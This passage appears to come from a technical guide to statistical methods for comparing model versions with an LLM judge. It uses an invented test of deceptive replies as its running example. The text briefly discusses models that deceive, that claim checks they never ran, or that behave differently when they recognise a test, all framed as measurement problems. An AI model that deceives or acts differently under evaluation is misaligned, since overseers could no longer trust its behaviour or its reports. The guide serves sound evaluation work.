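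*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) takes a different approach and doesn't estimate $s$ or $f$ at all. People label a random sample of the version's own replies, and the judge labels everything. Its refined form, PPI++, is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}}).$$

$\bar Y_{\text{labelled}}$ is the deception rate in the human labels, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the judge's flag rates on the remaining replies and on the labelled ones. The method starts from the human result and adjusts it if the labelled sample contains unusually many or few flags. Plain PPI sets $\lambda$ to 1. PPI++ uses the $\lambda$ that minimizes the variance, and this $\lambda$ is close to zero for a poor judge.

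Suppose people read 100 of the old version's 500 replies and find 3 deceptive ones, while the judge flags 5 of the same 100 and 15 of the other 400, or 3.75%. With the assumed error rates, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.41, and the estimated rate of deceptive replies is 3.0 + 0.41 × (3.75 − 5.0), or 2.5%.

To compare two versions, people can label both versions' replies to the same random sample of prompts. The formula then applies to the paired differences, with the human difference replacing $\bar Y$ and the judge's difference replacing $\hat p$.

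Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that even plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ gets as much precision as possible from yes-or-no labels. The gain over using human labels alone is still small when the behaviour is rare. For a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, their formulas imply that PPI++ can cut the variance of the human-only estimate by at most about 40% at a true rate of 2.6%, however many replies the judge scores, so 100 human labels give at most the precision of about 165 without the judge.

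For cases where labels are scarce, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose estimating the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, while restricting the error rates to plausible ranges based on the human labels. This adds some bias but reduces variance. It lowered the average squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% in a version that groups replies by the judge's confidence. Shen and colleagues assume that labelled and unlabelled replies come from the same model, so their method doesn't make it safe to borrow labels from the old version.

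### Redrawing labels and prompts together

A bootstrap can include the uncertainty from the human labels if it redraws them along with the test prompts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses this approach for every method he compares. For Rogan–Gladen with a separate calibration set for each version, it looks like this:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    T = redraw the test prompts, keeping both versions' flags together
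    for each version:
        C = redraw that version's human-labelled replies
        s = share of the deceptive replies in C that the judge flagged
        f = share of the clean replies in C that the judge flagged
        rate = (share of replies in T with a flag - f) / (s - f)
    store rate_new - rate_old

interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the stored differences
```

The two sets need separate draws because their sizes are fixed by design. If people labelled both versions' replies to the same prompts, the calibration draw should keep those pairs together too. For PPI++, the program redraws the labelled and unlabelled prompts separately and recomputes the estimate each time.

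The procedure fails when there are too few labels. A redraw with no deceptive replies has no value for $s$, and one where $s$ is close to $f$ gives an extremely large corrected rate. If either problem occurs in more than a few redraws, the calibration set is too small for the correction.

### Do the judge's errors cancel?

Kaplan argues that a comparison can largely do without human labels, which are expensive. To test for a change in behaviour, the judge has to treat both versions the same way, but it doesn't always have to be right. Its blind spots cancel, he writes, as long as they are the same before and after the change. The exceptions he gives are changes that fall entirely inside a blind spot and models that recognise a test and behave differently.

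This matches the equation for equal errors, but the errors still change the size of the difference, though not its direction. For example, he checked the model that labelled medical answers as harmful or safe on 200 held-out questions, each with one harmful and one correct answer. It labelled all the correct answers safe but recognised only 77% of the harmful ones. If it did equally well on the tested models' answers, the true harm rate for the most heavily contaminated version would be about 70%, not the 54% he reports, and the reported gaps between versions would be about 77% of their true size.

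Fiedler simulated a judge whose errors could differ between the two models. The models' true accuracies differed by 5 points, and the judge's $J$ was 0.3 for one model and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the other. Rogan–Gladen with one shared calibration became more biased as the gap in $J$ grew. At the largest gap, its estimate was further from the truth than the uncorrected difference, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed close to 95% coverage in these simulations.

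He then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Because the benchmark has an answer key, Fiedler knew the true difference. He used a third of the questions for calibration. The shared calibration used only Qwen's answers, to simulate comparing a new model that has no labels with an existing model that does. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

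| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the uncorrected difference favoured Qwen, with an interval far from zero. The shared calibration made the error more than twice as large. The judge marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only 75% of Gemma's. About three quarters of Gemma's answers were correct, so, by the equation for unequal errors, this gap alone lowers Gemma's apparent accuracy by more than 18 points.

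The judge's $J$ for Gemma was only 0.09, which explains why the separate Rogan–Gladen correction is useless there. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the difference. Fiedler takes this as a sign that no method is reliable with such a poor judge. But PPI++ relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, so a poor judge should widen its interval without making it wrong. A second judge gave nearly the same estimate, +13.3. The study used a single random split, so the overestimate may come from the particular questions that landed in the calibration set.

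Across four subjects and two judges, the uncorrected interval contained the true difference in two of eight comparisons, and Fiedler attributes both to luck. In law, Mistral Large overestimated each model's accuracy by 39 points, but the estimated difference between the models was still +2.5 points, close to the true +2.6. With the larger number of labels, the PPI++ interval contained the true difference in six of the eight comparisons, and both misses were in biology.

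The two papers agree on the mathematics. Kaplan's argument requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate for both versions, and in Fiedler's comparisons both rates often differed. Fiedler compared models from different companies, whose styles probably differ more than those of two versions of one model, so his results show that the judge's error rates can differ but not how often they do after an update. Kaplan doesn't establish that the rates are equal either. He cites his null test, in which two samples of the same model differed by about zero, as direct evidence that the judge's errors cancel. But in that test the judge scores the same model twice, so its error rates are equal by construction. The test measures noise and can't show whether the judge treats a fine-tuned model differently from the original.

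Some of Kaplan's results suggest that this can happen. The judge assigned a category even to replies that had misunderstood the question. When he set those replies aside, his main findings held, but the intervals for three marginal differences no longer excluded zero. One was a 5-point gain in alignment after fine-tuning on correct medical advice. A second judge, which graded replies from 1 to 7, had rated that fine-tuned version slightly lower than the original. The two judges used different scales and the differences were small, so this doesn't prove that the errors were unequal, but it does suggest that we can't assume a judge's bias is the same for both versions when they differ by only a few points. Unequal errors are a much less plausible explanation for his largest effects, such as a fall of 43 points.

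Fiedler recommends checking whether two models can share a calibration by estimating $J$ for each and seeing whether the interval for the gap between the two estimates includes zero. He stresses that passing this check isn't sufficient. In mathematics, the interval included zero but the shared correction was still badly wrong.

The check has another weakness when the behaviour is rare. If the false positive rate falls from 2% to 1% and the sensitivity from 80% to 79%, $J$ stays at 0.78, but the observed difference shifts by one percentage point. An evaluator testing for something like deception should therefore compare the false positive rates directly. Telling 2% from 1% with 80% power requires labelling about 2,300 randomly chosen clean replies from each version.

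### Checks on the judge

Several precautions take little effort. The same judge should score both versions' replies, with the same instructions and settings. If the old version's scores date from an earlier release, the evaluator should have the judge score the stored replies again, because the provider may have changed the judge since then.

The judge's input should not show which version wrote a reply. This means removing model names, dates and file labels, and mixing the two versions' replies in random order. Blinding doesn't stop a version's style from influencing the judge, which can be the more serious problem.

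Order matters more when the judge sees both replies and picks one. Shen and colleagues list positional bias, a preference for a reply because of where it appears, among the known faults of language-model judges. If a judge chose the first of two identical replies 60% of the time, and the old version always came first, the old version would win by 60 to 40. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes this bias. It is best to count a pair as a tie if its verdict changes with the order. Fiedler notes that the other errors remain, because a win rate depends on the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate in the same way a flag rate does.

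Scoring the same replies twice shows how much of the noise comes from the judge. When Kaplan did this with 600 replies, 98.5% received the same label. In the deception test, the same consistency would mean about 15 changed labels among 1,000 replies, which is a lot compared with 35 flags. High consistency doesn't show that the labels are right, since a judge that mislabels the same replies every time would be 100% consistent.

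Only human labels can show how often the judge is wrong. The sample has to include unflagged replies, and the analysis has to weight each group by its real share. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) did this for a judge that decides whether AI agents testing computer security went beyond the limits a client had set. An expert labelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model. Of the flagged runs, 36 were real violations and 14 were false alarms. None of the unflagged runs contained a violation. In this sample, the judge cleared 50 of the 64 clean runs, or 78%. But half the sample was flagged runs, while the judge had flagged only about 27% of all the runs it reviewed. Weighting the two groups by their real shares raises the proportion of clean runs it cleared to 90.5%.

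The same audit found no violations in 50 unflagged runs, which put the judge's sensitivity at 100%. But with a sample this small, the true violation rate among unflagged runs could be up to about 6%. Across all 882 unflagged runs, that would mean about 50 missed violations and a sensitivity of about 82%. Caldwell and colleagues also applied one pair of error rates to all eight models they compared, which is the shared calibration that Fiedler warns about.

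In the deception test, a person can read all 35 flagged replies in an afternoon, without knowing which version wrote them. This shows how many flags are false for each version, which answers the question about false positive rates for this test without thousands of labels. Missed deception is harder to find. If a person reads 100 of the old version's 480 unflagged replies, each deceptive reply they find adds 4.8 to the estimated number of missed cases, or almost one percentage point to the estimated deception rate. Even if they find none, there could still be about 12 missed cases, more than the judge caught.

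A more lenient second judge can pick out suspicious replies for a person to read. The evaluator then samples more heavily from those, includes some of the rest and reweights the results, as with an enriched prompt set. Dobi and colleagues choose content for labelling in much the same way, using risk scores from other models, and they draw their validation samples this way too. They report uncorrected estimates while the false positive rate is small and switch to Rogan–Gladen when it exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the deception test, the false positive rate is half the old version's measured rate, well above that threshold.

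Auditing only the 23 discordant examples would overstate the judge's false positive rate, because half of the replies in those examples are flagged, compared with 3.5% in the whole test. If false flags fall on prompts at random, about 10 of the 14 flags that only the old version received are false, as are nearly all of the 9 that only the new version received. The audit would then show about 19 false flags among about 42 clean replies, a false positive rate of 45% instead of 2%.

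Using such an audit only to delete false flags doesn't work either, because it can't recover differences that the judge missed. It would leave about 4 deceptive replies from the old version and none from the new, a difference of −0.8 points instead of −1.3. If the new version had learned to deceive in a way the judge doesn't detect, most of the evidence would be in the replies to the 471 prompts on which neither version received a flag, and nobody would read those replies.

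## Which examples changed, and which changes exceed run-to-run noise

A list of changed examples can mislead as easily as an average can, because rerunning an unchanged model also changes the results on some examples.

### Gains, losses and churn

Comparing each prompt's flag under the two versions gives four possible transitions. In the invented deception test, 6 prompts kept their flag, 14 lost it, 9 gained one and 471 never had one. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, call an example that goes from wrong to right recovered and one that goes from right to wrong regressed. With $R$ recovered and $G$ regressed examples,

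$$\text{net change} = R - G, \qquad \text{churn} = R + G.$$

The average depends only on the net change, so opposite changes cancel. In the deception test, 23 flags changed but the total fell by only 5. Mitra and Mahmud found the same effect when they had one model rewrite another's instructions for deciding whether a courtroom statement is hearsay. The new instructions raised the score by only one question out of 49, because 7 answers went from wrong to right and 6 went from right to wrong.

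Two models' accuracy scores limit the possible churn between them but don't determine it. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues point out in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) that churn between classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91% can be anywhere from 1% to 19%.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) measured churn in published test results for compressed models, which store their numbers at lower precision to save memory. It used 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but 128 of these still had some churn, and the median churn across the 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, which had 198 questions, the compressed model got 34 wrong that the original had got right, and 34 right that the original had got wrong.

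### Comparing a version with itself

The evaluator can estimate how much churn is noise by running the old version a second time on the same prompts and comparing the two runs. In the invented data, the second run has flagged responses on 19 prompts.

| | Old version against new version | Old version against its own second run |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged both times | 6 | 9 |
| Flagged only the first time | 14 | 11 |
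| Flagged only the second time | 9 | 10 |
| Never flagged | 471 | 470 |
| **Discordant examples** | **23** | **21** |

The flag changes on 21 prompts between runs of the same model and on 23 between versions. Most of the changes between versions could therefore be run-to-run noise.

The excess churn has a precise meaning. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the chances that the old and new versions get a flag on prompt $i$. Two runs of the old version disagree on that prompt with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, and one run of each version with probability $p_i(1-q_i)+q_i(1-p_i)$. If the evaluator subtracts the average of the two versions' own re-run churn from the churn between versions, the expected remainder is

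$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-q_i)^2,$$

the average squared change in the chance of a flag. Changes in opposite directions don't cancel here, because squaring makes them all positive.

The invented data include no second run of the new version. If its re-run churn were also 4.2%, the excess would be 0.4 points, or 2 prompts out of 500. We would expect that excess if two prompts had gone from always flagged to never flagged, or the reverse, and nothing else had changed. But the standard error could be as large as 1.3 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no change to 15 complete reversals. Given the self-comparison, the 23 discordant examples are weak evidence of change, but the versions may still behave differently.

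Each version needs its own second run, because run-to-run variation differs between models. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), two runs of the same models gave different results for 221 of 4,116 model-query pairs (5.37%). The rate ranged from zero for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 10.88% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The judge should score the second run from scratch, since its inconsistency is part of the noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had two releases of Claude Sonnet judge the same items from the Arena-Hard benchmark more than once. One release changed 5.16% of its verdicts and the other 14.71%.

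Re-runs can also understate the noise. At temperature zero, with everything else fixed, a model may repeat every answer exactly. The measured noise is then zero, so every difference between versions looks real, even one that an irrelevant change in the setup could have caused. For example, many models receive a hidden preamble containing the current date. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks at temperature zero, and re-runs with the same date were identical. Moving the date forward by one day switched a median of 4.3% of items between correct and incorrect, and changing the batch size (the number of prompts processed together) switched 4.2%. Between two random dates from 2024 to 2026, the median was 6.6%, while the score typically moved by only 2.3 points.

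An evaluator who ran the old version in March and the new one in May may be measuring the effect of the different dates. The best solution is to run both versions with the same fixed date and settings. If the old replies can't be replaced, the evaluator should do the second run of the old version under the new version's conditions.

These results make Singh's published churn figures harder to interpret, because his figures compare single runs and so include whatever churn a re-run of the original would have produced. Among the more recent compressed models in his data, which all come from one vendor, the median churn was 4.8%, hardly more than Zahran and colleagues got from a new date or batch size. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this doesn't prove that compression was harmless, but 4.8% churn isn't clear evidence that it changed anything.

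Singh also stresses that the median churn is about five times the median net change. Such a ratio is little help in telling whether a model has changed. In the deception test, it is 23/5, or 4.6, between the versions and 21/1, or 21, between two runs of the same version. The ratio is highest when the net change is close to zero, as it usually is for an unchanged model.

Sometimes the self-comparison does support a real change. When Mitra and Mahmud re-ran an unchanged prompt on 42 instruction-following tasks, one outcome changed, compared with ten for an edited prompt. The two prompts had different starting points, so the comparison isn't exact, but run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

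### Why the old version's failures seem to improve

Developers often check only whether the new version fixes the old version's failures, which overstates the improvement. In the deception test, the new version passes 14 of the 20 prompts that the old version failed, but the old version passes 11 of the same 20 when it is run again.

This is *regression to the mean*. Some of the original flags were bad luck, which doesn't carry over to the next run. The second run suggests that the average chance of a flag on these 20 prompts was about 45% (9 in 20), not 100%.

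Someone who reads only the new version's failures would draw the opposite conclusion, that the model has got worse, because 9 of the 15 prompts flagged for the new version were clean for the old one.

The 20 original failures were chosen from the old version's first run, so a fair comparison on them uses the old version's second run and the new version. The second run has 9 flags on these prompts (45%) and the new version has 6 (30%), a difference of about one standard error with only 20 prompts. On the other 480 prompts, which had no flags in the first run, the new version has 9 flags and the second run has 10, so there is no sign of extra new failures.

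Two runs can't show which prompts are dangerous. Results like these would arise if 40 prompts each had a 50% chance of a flag and the rest had none. They would also arise if 10 prompts were flagged every time and the other 490 each had a 2% chance. In both cases we would expect about 20 flags per run, about 10 of them on the same prompts. A developer would want to examine 40 prompts in the first case and 10 in the second, but could distinguish the two cases only by sampling more answers to each prompt.

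### Testing one prompt at a time

If each version answers every prompt several times, the evaluator can estimate the chance of a flag (or of a correct answer) on each prompt and check whether it differs between the versions.

Clinical psychologists have a similar problem when they want to know whether one patient has improved by more than the error of the questionnaire. Their standard tool is the *reliable change index* (RCI), which Jacobson and Truax introduced in 1991. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applies it to language models, with a question in place of the patient:

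$$RCI_i = \frac{\hat p_{\text{new},i}-\hat p_{\text{old},i}}{\sqrt{SEM_{\text{old}}^2+SEM_{\text{new}}^2}}, \qquad SEM = SD(\hat p)\,\sqrt{1-r}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers to a question, $SD(\hat p)$ is its standard deviation across questions, and $r$ is the reliability. To estimate $r$, Cacioli split the answers to each question into random halves and measured how closely the two halves agreed across questions. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

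He gave two pairs of small models 2,000 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and collected ten answers per question. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, while 11.0% of the questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably got worse, for a total churn of 21%. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while 15.3% improved and 12.7% got worse, for a churn of 28%. The paper's counts for Llama are not quite consistent, and in one place they imply a churn of about 30%.

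Cacioli also compared the two Llama models using one answer per question from each, at temperature zero. Of the 425 questions with a reliable change, 179 (42%) had the same result under both versions. Of the 329 questions that switched between right and wrong, 83 (25%) had no reliable change. Those 83 are about 5% of all questions without a reliable change, although the abstract gives that share as 25%.

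However, the index applies the same error to every question, and that error is too small for noisy questions because it is averaged over many that the models always get right or always get wrong, where there is almost no noise. As a result, a difference of two answers in ten was enough to count as reliable in both comparisons. If two identical models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores out of ten will differ by two or more half the time. In the version of the deception test where 40 prompts have a 50% chance of a flag, the index would count about 20 changes as reliable between two copies of the same model, given ten answers per prompt.

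Cacioli acknowledges that the error should vary with the pass rate and suggests models that allow for this. He also reports finding more changes when the error is estimated separately for each level of difficulty. That could be because very easy and very hard questions then have almost no measured error. Separate estimates also wouldn't remove false alarms among questions of medium difficulty.

His permutation check doesn't show how many of the changes are noise. The thresholds he reports are what we would expect from swapping each question's whole set of ten answers between the versions, which turns improvements into deteriorations but leaves the number of changes the same. Many of the changes are still too large to dismiss as noise. The median reliable change was 5 answers in ten for Llama and 9 in ten for Qwen. The evidence for substantial change in both directions is therefore convincing,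 but the exact figures of 21% and 28% are less so, as is the 42% that depends on them.

### Controlling false discoveries

A safer method tests each prompt with its own counts. Xu and Wu (2026) did this in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, running each of 900 prompts 50 times on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. To compare two versions on a prompt, they used *Fisher's exact test*, which calculates how often randomly assigning the version labels to the 100 answers would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

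Testing hundreds of prompts at the 5% level would produce some false alarms, so Xu and Wu used the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*. It sorts the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/n$, and marks the first $k$ prompts as changed. On average, at most about 5% of the marked prompts will be false alarms. Xu and Wu also required the pass rate to move by at least 20 points. The table gives their results for the two consecutive updates.

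| Update | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA (knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard (mathematics) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

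Every row has changes in both directions. Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels among the individual answers to each question and reran the whole analysis, repeating this 1,000 times. At least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes. This is a much stronger check than swapping whole sets of answers.

It still treats all 100 answers as interchangeable apart from the model. Xu and Wu collected the answers one model at a time over two weeks, so a hidden date or another change on the provider's side could have contributed to the differences. They also chose benchmarks on which the models' answers varied, so the shares are probably higher than on a typical test.

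Single answers were a poor guide to reliable changes here too. Xu and Wu drew one answer per model for each question and compared the results with the full analysis. Of 457 reliable changes, 232 (51%) did not show up in the single answers and another 18 appeared in the opposite direction. The single answers produced 396 discordant examples, of which 207 (52%) matched a reliable change in the same direction.

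For the deception test, collecting 50 answers to every prompt from both versions would take 50,000 replies. If only one prompt had changed, and the old version's answers to it were never flagged, the new version would need at least 13 flagged answers out of 50 for the change to pass the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold. With ten answers per version, all ten of the new version's answers would have to be flagged. The threshold is less strict when more prompts have changed, and with 20 changed prompts, about 10 flagged answers out of 50 on each would be enough.

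A smaller plan is to collect 50 new replies from each version on the 23 discordant prompts, which takes 2,300 replies. The test must leave out the original replies because they were used to choose these prompts, so including them would reintroduce regression to the mean. This plan misses prompts where the risk of deception changed but the first replies didn't differ. If the chance of deception on a prompt rises from zero to 20%, there is an 80% chance that a single reply from each version shows no difference. Adding a random 50 of the other 477 prompts takes another 5,000 replies and gives some idea of how many such changes the plan misses.

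### Predicting which examples will get worse

Evaluators could save more effort if they knew in advance which examples to check. Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict which correct answers would become wrong in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, using six benchmarks and six updates of open models. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen regression above a randomly chosen example that didn't regress, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

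On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, low confidence in the new version's answer was a good signal, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85 for the five main updates. For code and harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the new answer often helped. No signal was best for every task or update, and combining several rarely helped.

The high scores apply only when the evaluator already knows the old answer was correct. Without that knowledge, the scores on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, presumably because the new version also has low confidence on many questions the old version got wrong, and those can't regress.

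Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. In one of three highlighted cases, Gemma 2 on 164 programming problems, this raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, or about three problems. In the other two, it gave no clear net gain because it also replaced correct new answers with wrong old ones.

Each regression was defined by one answer from each version, so some of the regressions are probably noise. A low-confidence answer is likely to change after any small disturbance, whether or not an update has made the model worse. An evaluator can check for such noise by testing whether the signal that predicts regressions also predicts changes between two runs of the old version. If it predicts both equally well, it is detecting unstable prompts rather than damage from the update.

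### Reading the discordant replies

You can't tell from counts why a flag changed, so someone has to read the replies. On IFBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when Xu and Wu used a marking program that ignored small differences in format, so almost all of the drop came from formatting. Such differences may be serious for software that processes the replies automatically but unimportant to a person reading them.

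A reader who knows which reply is new tends to find the change they expect. Readers should therefore see each prompt's two replies in random order, without the version names or the judge's flags, and write down whether each reply is deceptive and how the two differ before seeing the labels. Agreeing on categories beforehand, such as "claims a check it never ran" or "leaves out a known risk", helps because free-form descriptions are easy to reinterpret later to support a favored explanation.

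The pile also needs pairs that didn't change. For the deception test, it could contain the 23 discordant prompts, the 6 flagged under both versions and perhaps 30 of the 471 flagged under neither. Without the unchanged pairs, a reader who notices that the new version sounds more cautious on the discordant prompts can't tell whether it also sounds more cautious on the others.

The 21 prompts whose replies changed between the old version's two runs are a useful control. The reader sees these pairs in the same format as the 23 pairs from different versions and doesn't know that both replies came from one model. If they report as many meaningful differences in the control pairs as in the others, their explanations of the update probably describe noise. If one kind of deception appears repeatedly in the new version's replies and never in either run of the old one, it is worth testing separately,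 with new prompts written to elicit it.

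## Correlations across examples and what they can show

Someone reading the discordant replies might notice that most of the flags that disappeared were on prompts that looked like tests. A correlation can measure such a pattern with a number from −1 to +1 that shows how closely two quantities rise and fall together across the examples. Comparing two versions can produce three correlations that are easy to confuse.

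| Correlation between | Question it answers | Value in the deception test |
|---|---|---|
| The old and new versions' scores | Do both versions draw flags on the same prompts? | 0.32 |
| Two measures on the same replies, such as mentioning a test and behaving well | Do the two features tend to occur together? | Not measured |
| The paired difference and a property of the prompt | Did the versions differ more on some prompts than on others? | −0.16, for test-like prompts |

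None of these correlations gives the average change. Swapping the labels "old" and "new" would leave the correlation between the versions at 0.32 but change the difference from −1.0 to +1.0 points. On a graded scale, adding one point to every score of the new version would raise its average and leave every correlation unchanged.

### Do both versions draw flags on the same prompts?

For two yes-or-no scores, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation equals the *phi coefficient*, as *smartcor* (2026), a paper on choosing correlation methods automatically, proves. It comes straight from the four cells of the table:

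$$\phi = \frac{6 \times 471 - 14 \times 9}{\sqrt{20 \times 480 \times 15 \times 485}} = 0.32.$$

A correlation of +1 was never possible here. It would require both versions to draw flags on exactly the same prompts, but the old version has 20 flags and the new one 15. The closest they could come is for all 15 to fall on prompts where the old version also has a flag. *Network constraints on the mixing patterns of binary node metadata* (2019), which studies networks whose members carry yes-or-no labels, derives the ceiling. With the new version's rate as the lower of the two,

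$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{old}})}{p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{new}})}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.96}{0.04 \times 0.97}} = 0.86.$$

The lower limit is much closer to zero. If the two sets of flags didn't overlap at all, the correlation would be only −0.04, because two rare events would seldom occur together even if they were independent.

*Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) shows that phi can reach both −1 and +1 only when both rates are 50%, and concludes that it is not a particularly useful measure for events. That criticism is fair when comparing tests with different flag rates, since a phi of 0.32 may be near the maximum on one test and far below it on another. But Miller's formula for the paired standard error uses exactly this correlation, without rescaling.

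The correlation must also be calculated for the score being reported. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) compared five fine-tuned variants of one small model on two benchmarks, MMLU with 14,042 questions and GSM8K with 1,319. The typical correlation between two variants was about 0.90 across all the questions pooled. For the average of the two benchmark scores it was 0.46, because GSM8K contributed 91% of that average's sampling variance and the variants agreed much less on it. Redrawing MMLU's subjects instead of its individual questions raised the figure to 0.92. An evaluator who averages a deception test with other tests therefore can't use the correlation from the pooled prompts in the formula. Computing the interval directly from redrawn examples avoids the problem.

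With only six prompts flagged under both versions, the 0.32 is itself imprecise. Its bootstrap interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5.

### Correcting for noise

Each version answered each prompt once, and the luck of a single reply weakens the correlation. The old version's flags correlate at only 0.44 with the flags from its own re-run. This figure is the score's *reliability*, the share of its variation between prompts that would reappear in another run. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed dividing by the reliabilities to undo the effect:

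$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_{\text{old}} \times \text{rel}_{\text{new}}}} = \frac{0.32}{\sqrt{0.44 \times 0.44}} \approx 0.73.$$

The corrected value estimates how strongly the prompts' underlying chances of a flag correlate between the two versions. It guards against reading 0.32 as a sign that the update moved deception to different prompts. If the update had cut the chance of a flag by a quarter on every prompt, those chances would be perfectly correlated. But with a reliability of 0.44 for the old version, the flags from single replies would correlate at only about 0.38.

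The corrected correlation of 0.73 assumes that the new version's flags are as reliable as the old version's, but nobody ran the new version twice to check. If its re-run churn were 4.2%, like the old version's, its lower flag rate would make its reliability about 0.28 and raise the corrected correlation to 0.92. The old version's reliability is also uncertain, with an interval from about 0.25 to 0.63. Using 0.25 for both versions gives a corrected correlation of 1.3, which is impossible, and using 0.63 gives 0.5.

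A reliability estimate from one test can't be applied to another either, because reliability depends on how varied the examples are. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.7%. A common reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the simulated answers differed in quality.

The corrected correlation also should not go into Miller's formula, which describes the scores the evaluator has, including their noise. Using the corrected 0.73 instead of the observed 0.32 would shrink the standard error of the difference from 0.96 to 0.61 points without any new data.

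### When to leave the correlation uncorrected

*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, October 2026) shows how badly the correction can fail. Within each of the 100 classes of an image collection, Li and Ni correlated two scores of how hard an image is for a model to learn, using about 500 images per class and two training runs. Spearman's formula gave values outside the range −1 to 1 in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. The formula divides by a term based on the estimated reliabilities, some of which were close to zero, so it could produce very large values.

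Li and Ni prove that the correction's average squared error is still infinite when the reliabilities are estimated from separate runs, even if we consider only the cases where both estimates are positive. The risk falls quickly as the number of examples and the reliability increase.

In their alternative, the evaluator first uses an F-test at the 10% level to check whether each reliability is distinguishable from zero. If either fails the test, the evaluator reports the uncorrected correlation and says that they declined to correct it. If both pass, the evaluator divides by the upper confidence bound of each reliability instead of the estimate, so the correction is more likely to be too small than too large.

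In simulations with a true correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.2, this rule made no correction 87% of the time with 50 examples, and its average squared error was 0.12, the same as with no correction. With 500 examples, it made no correction 12% of the time and cut the error from 0.105 to 0.048. The rule's caution leads to larger errors when the true correlation is high. With a true correlation of 0.8 and 50 examples, its error was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for another method that uses the bootstrap to set a minimum reliability.

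In the deception test, we can't properly apply the rule to the correlation between versions, because we don't know the new version's reliability. Even if we use the old version's reliability instead, the usual upper bound assumes equal noise on every example. Rare flags violate this assumption badly, since prompts with no flags in either run show no variation. Li and Ni's method then also requires a bound from redrawn examples. That bound is about 0.57 here, and the correlation corrected with it happens to be about 0.57 too, well below 0.73.

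The case for not correcting a correlation for unreliability is much stronger when one of the quantities is the paired difference, because subtraction removes what the versions have in common and keeps the noise of both. Only the excess churn of 0.4 points, about 9% of the churn between versions, looked like lasting change, and even that was indistinguishable from zero. Correcting the correlation of −0.16 with a reliability of 0.09 would give −0.55. If the lasting change were 0.1 points instead of 0.4, the corrected value would be −1.1, which is impossible for a correlation.

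### Telling a true zero from a noisy one

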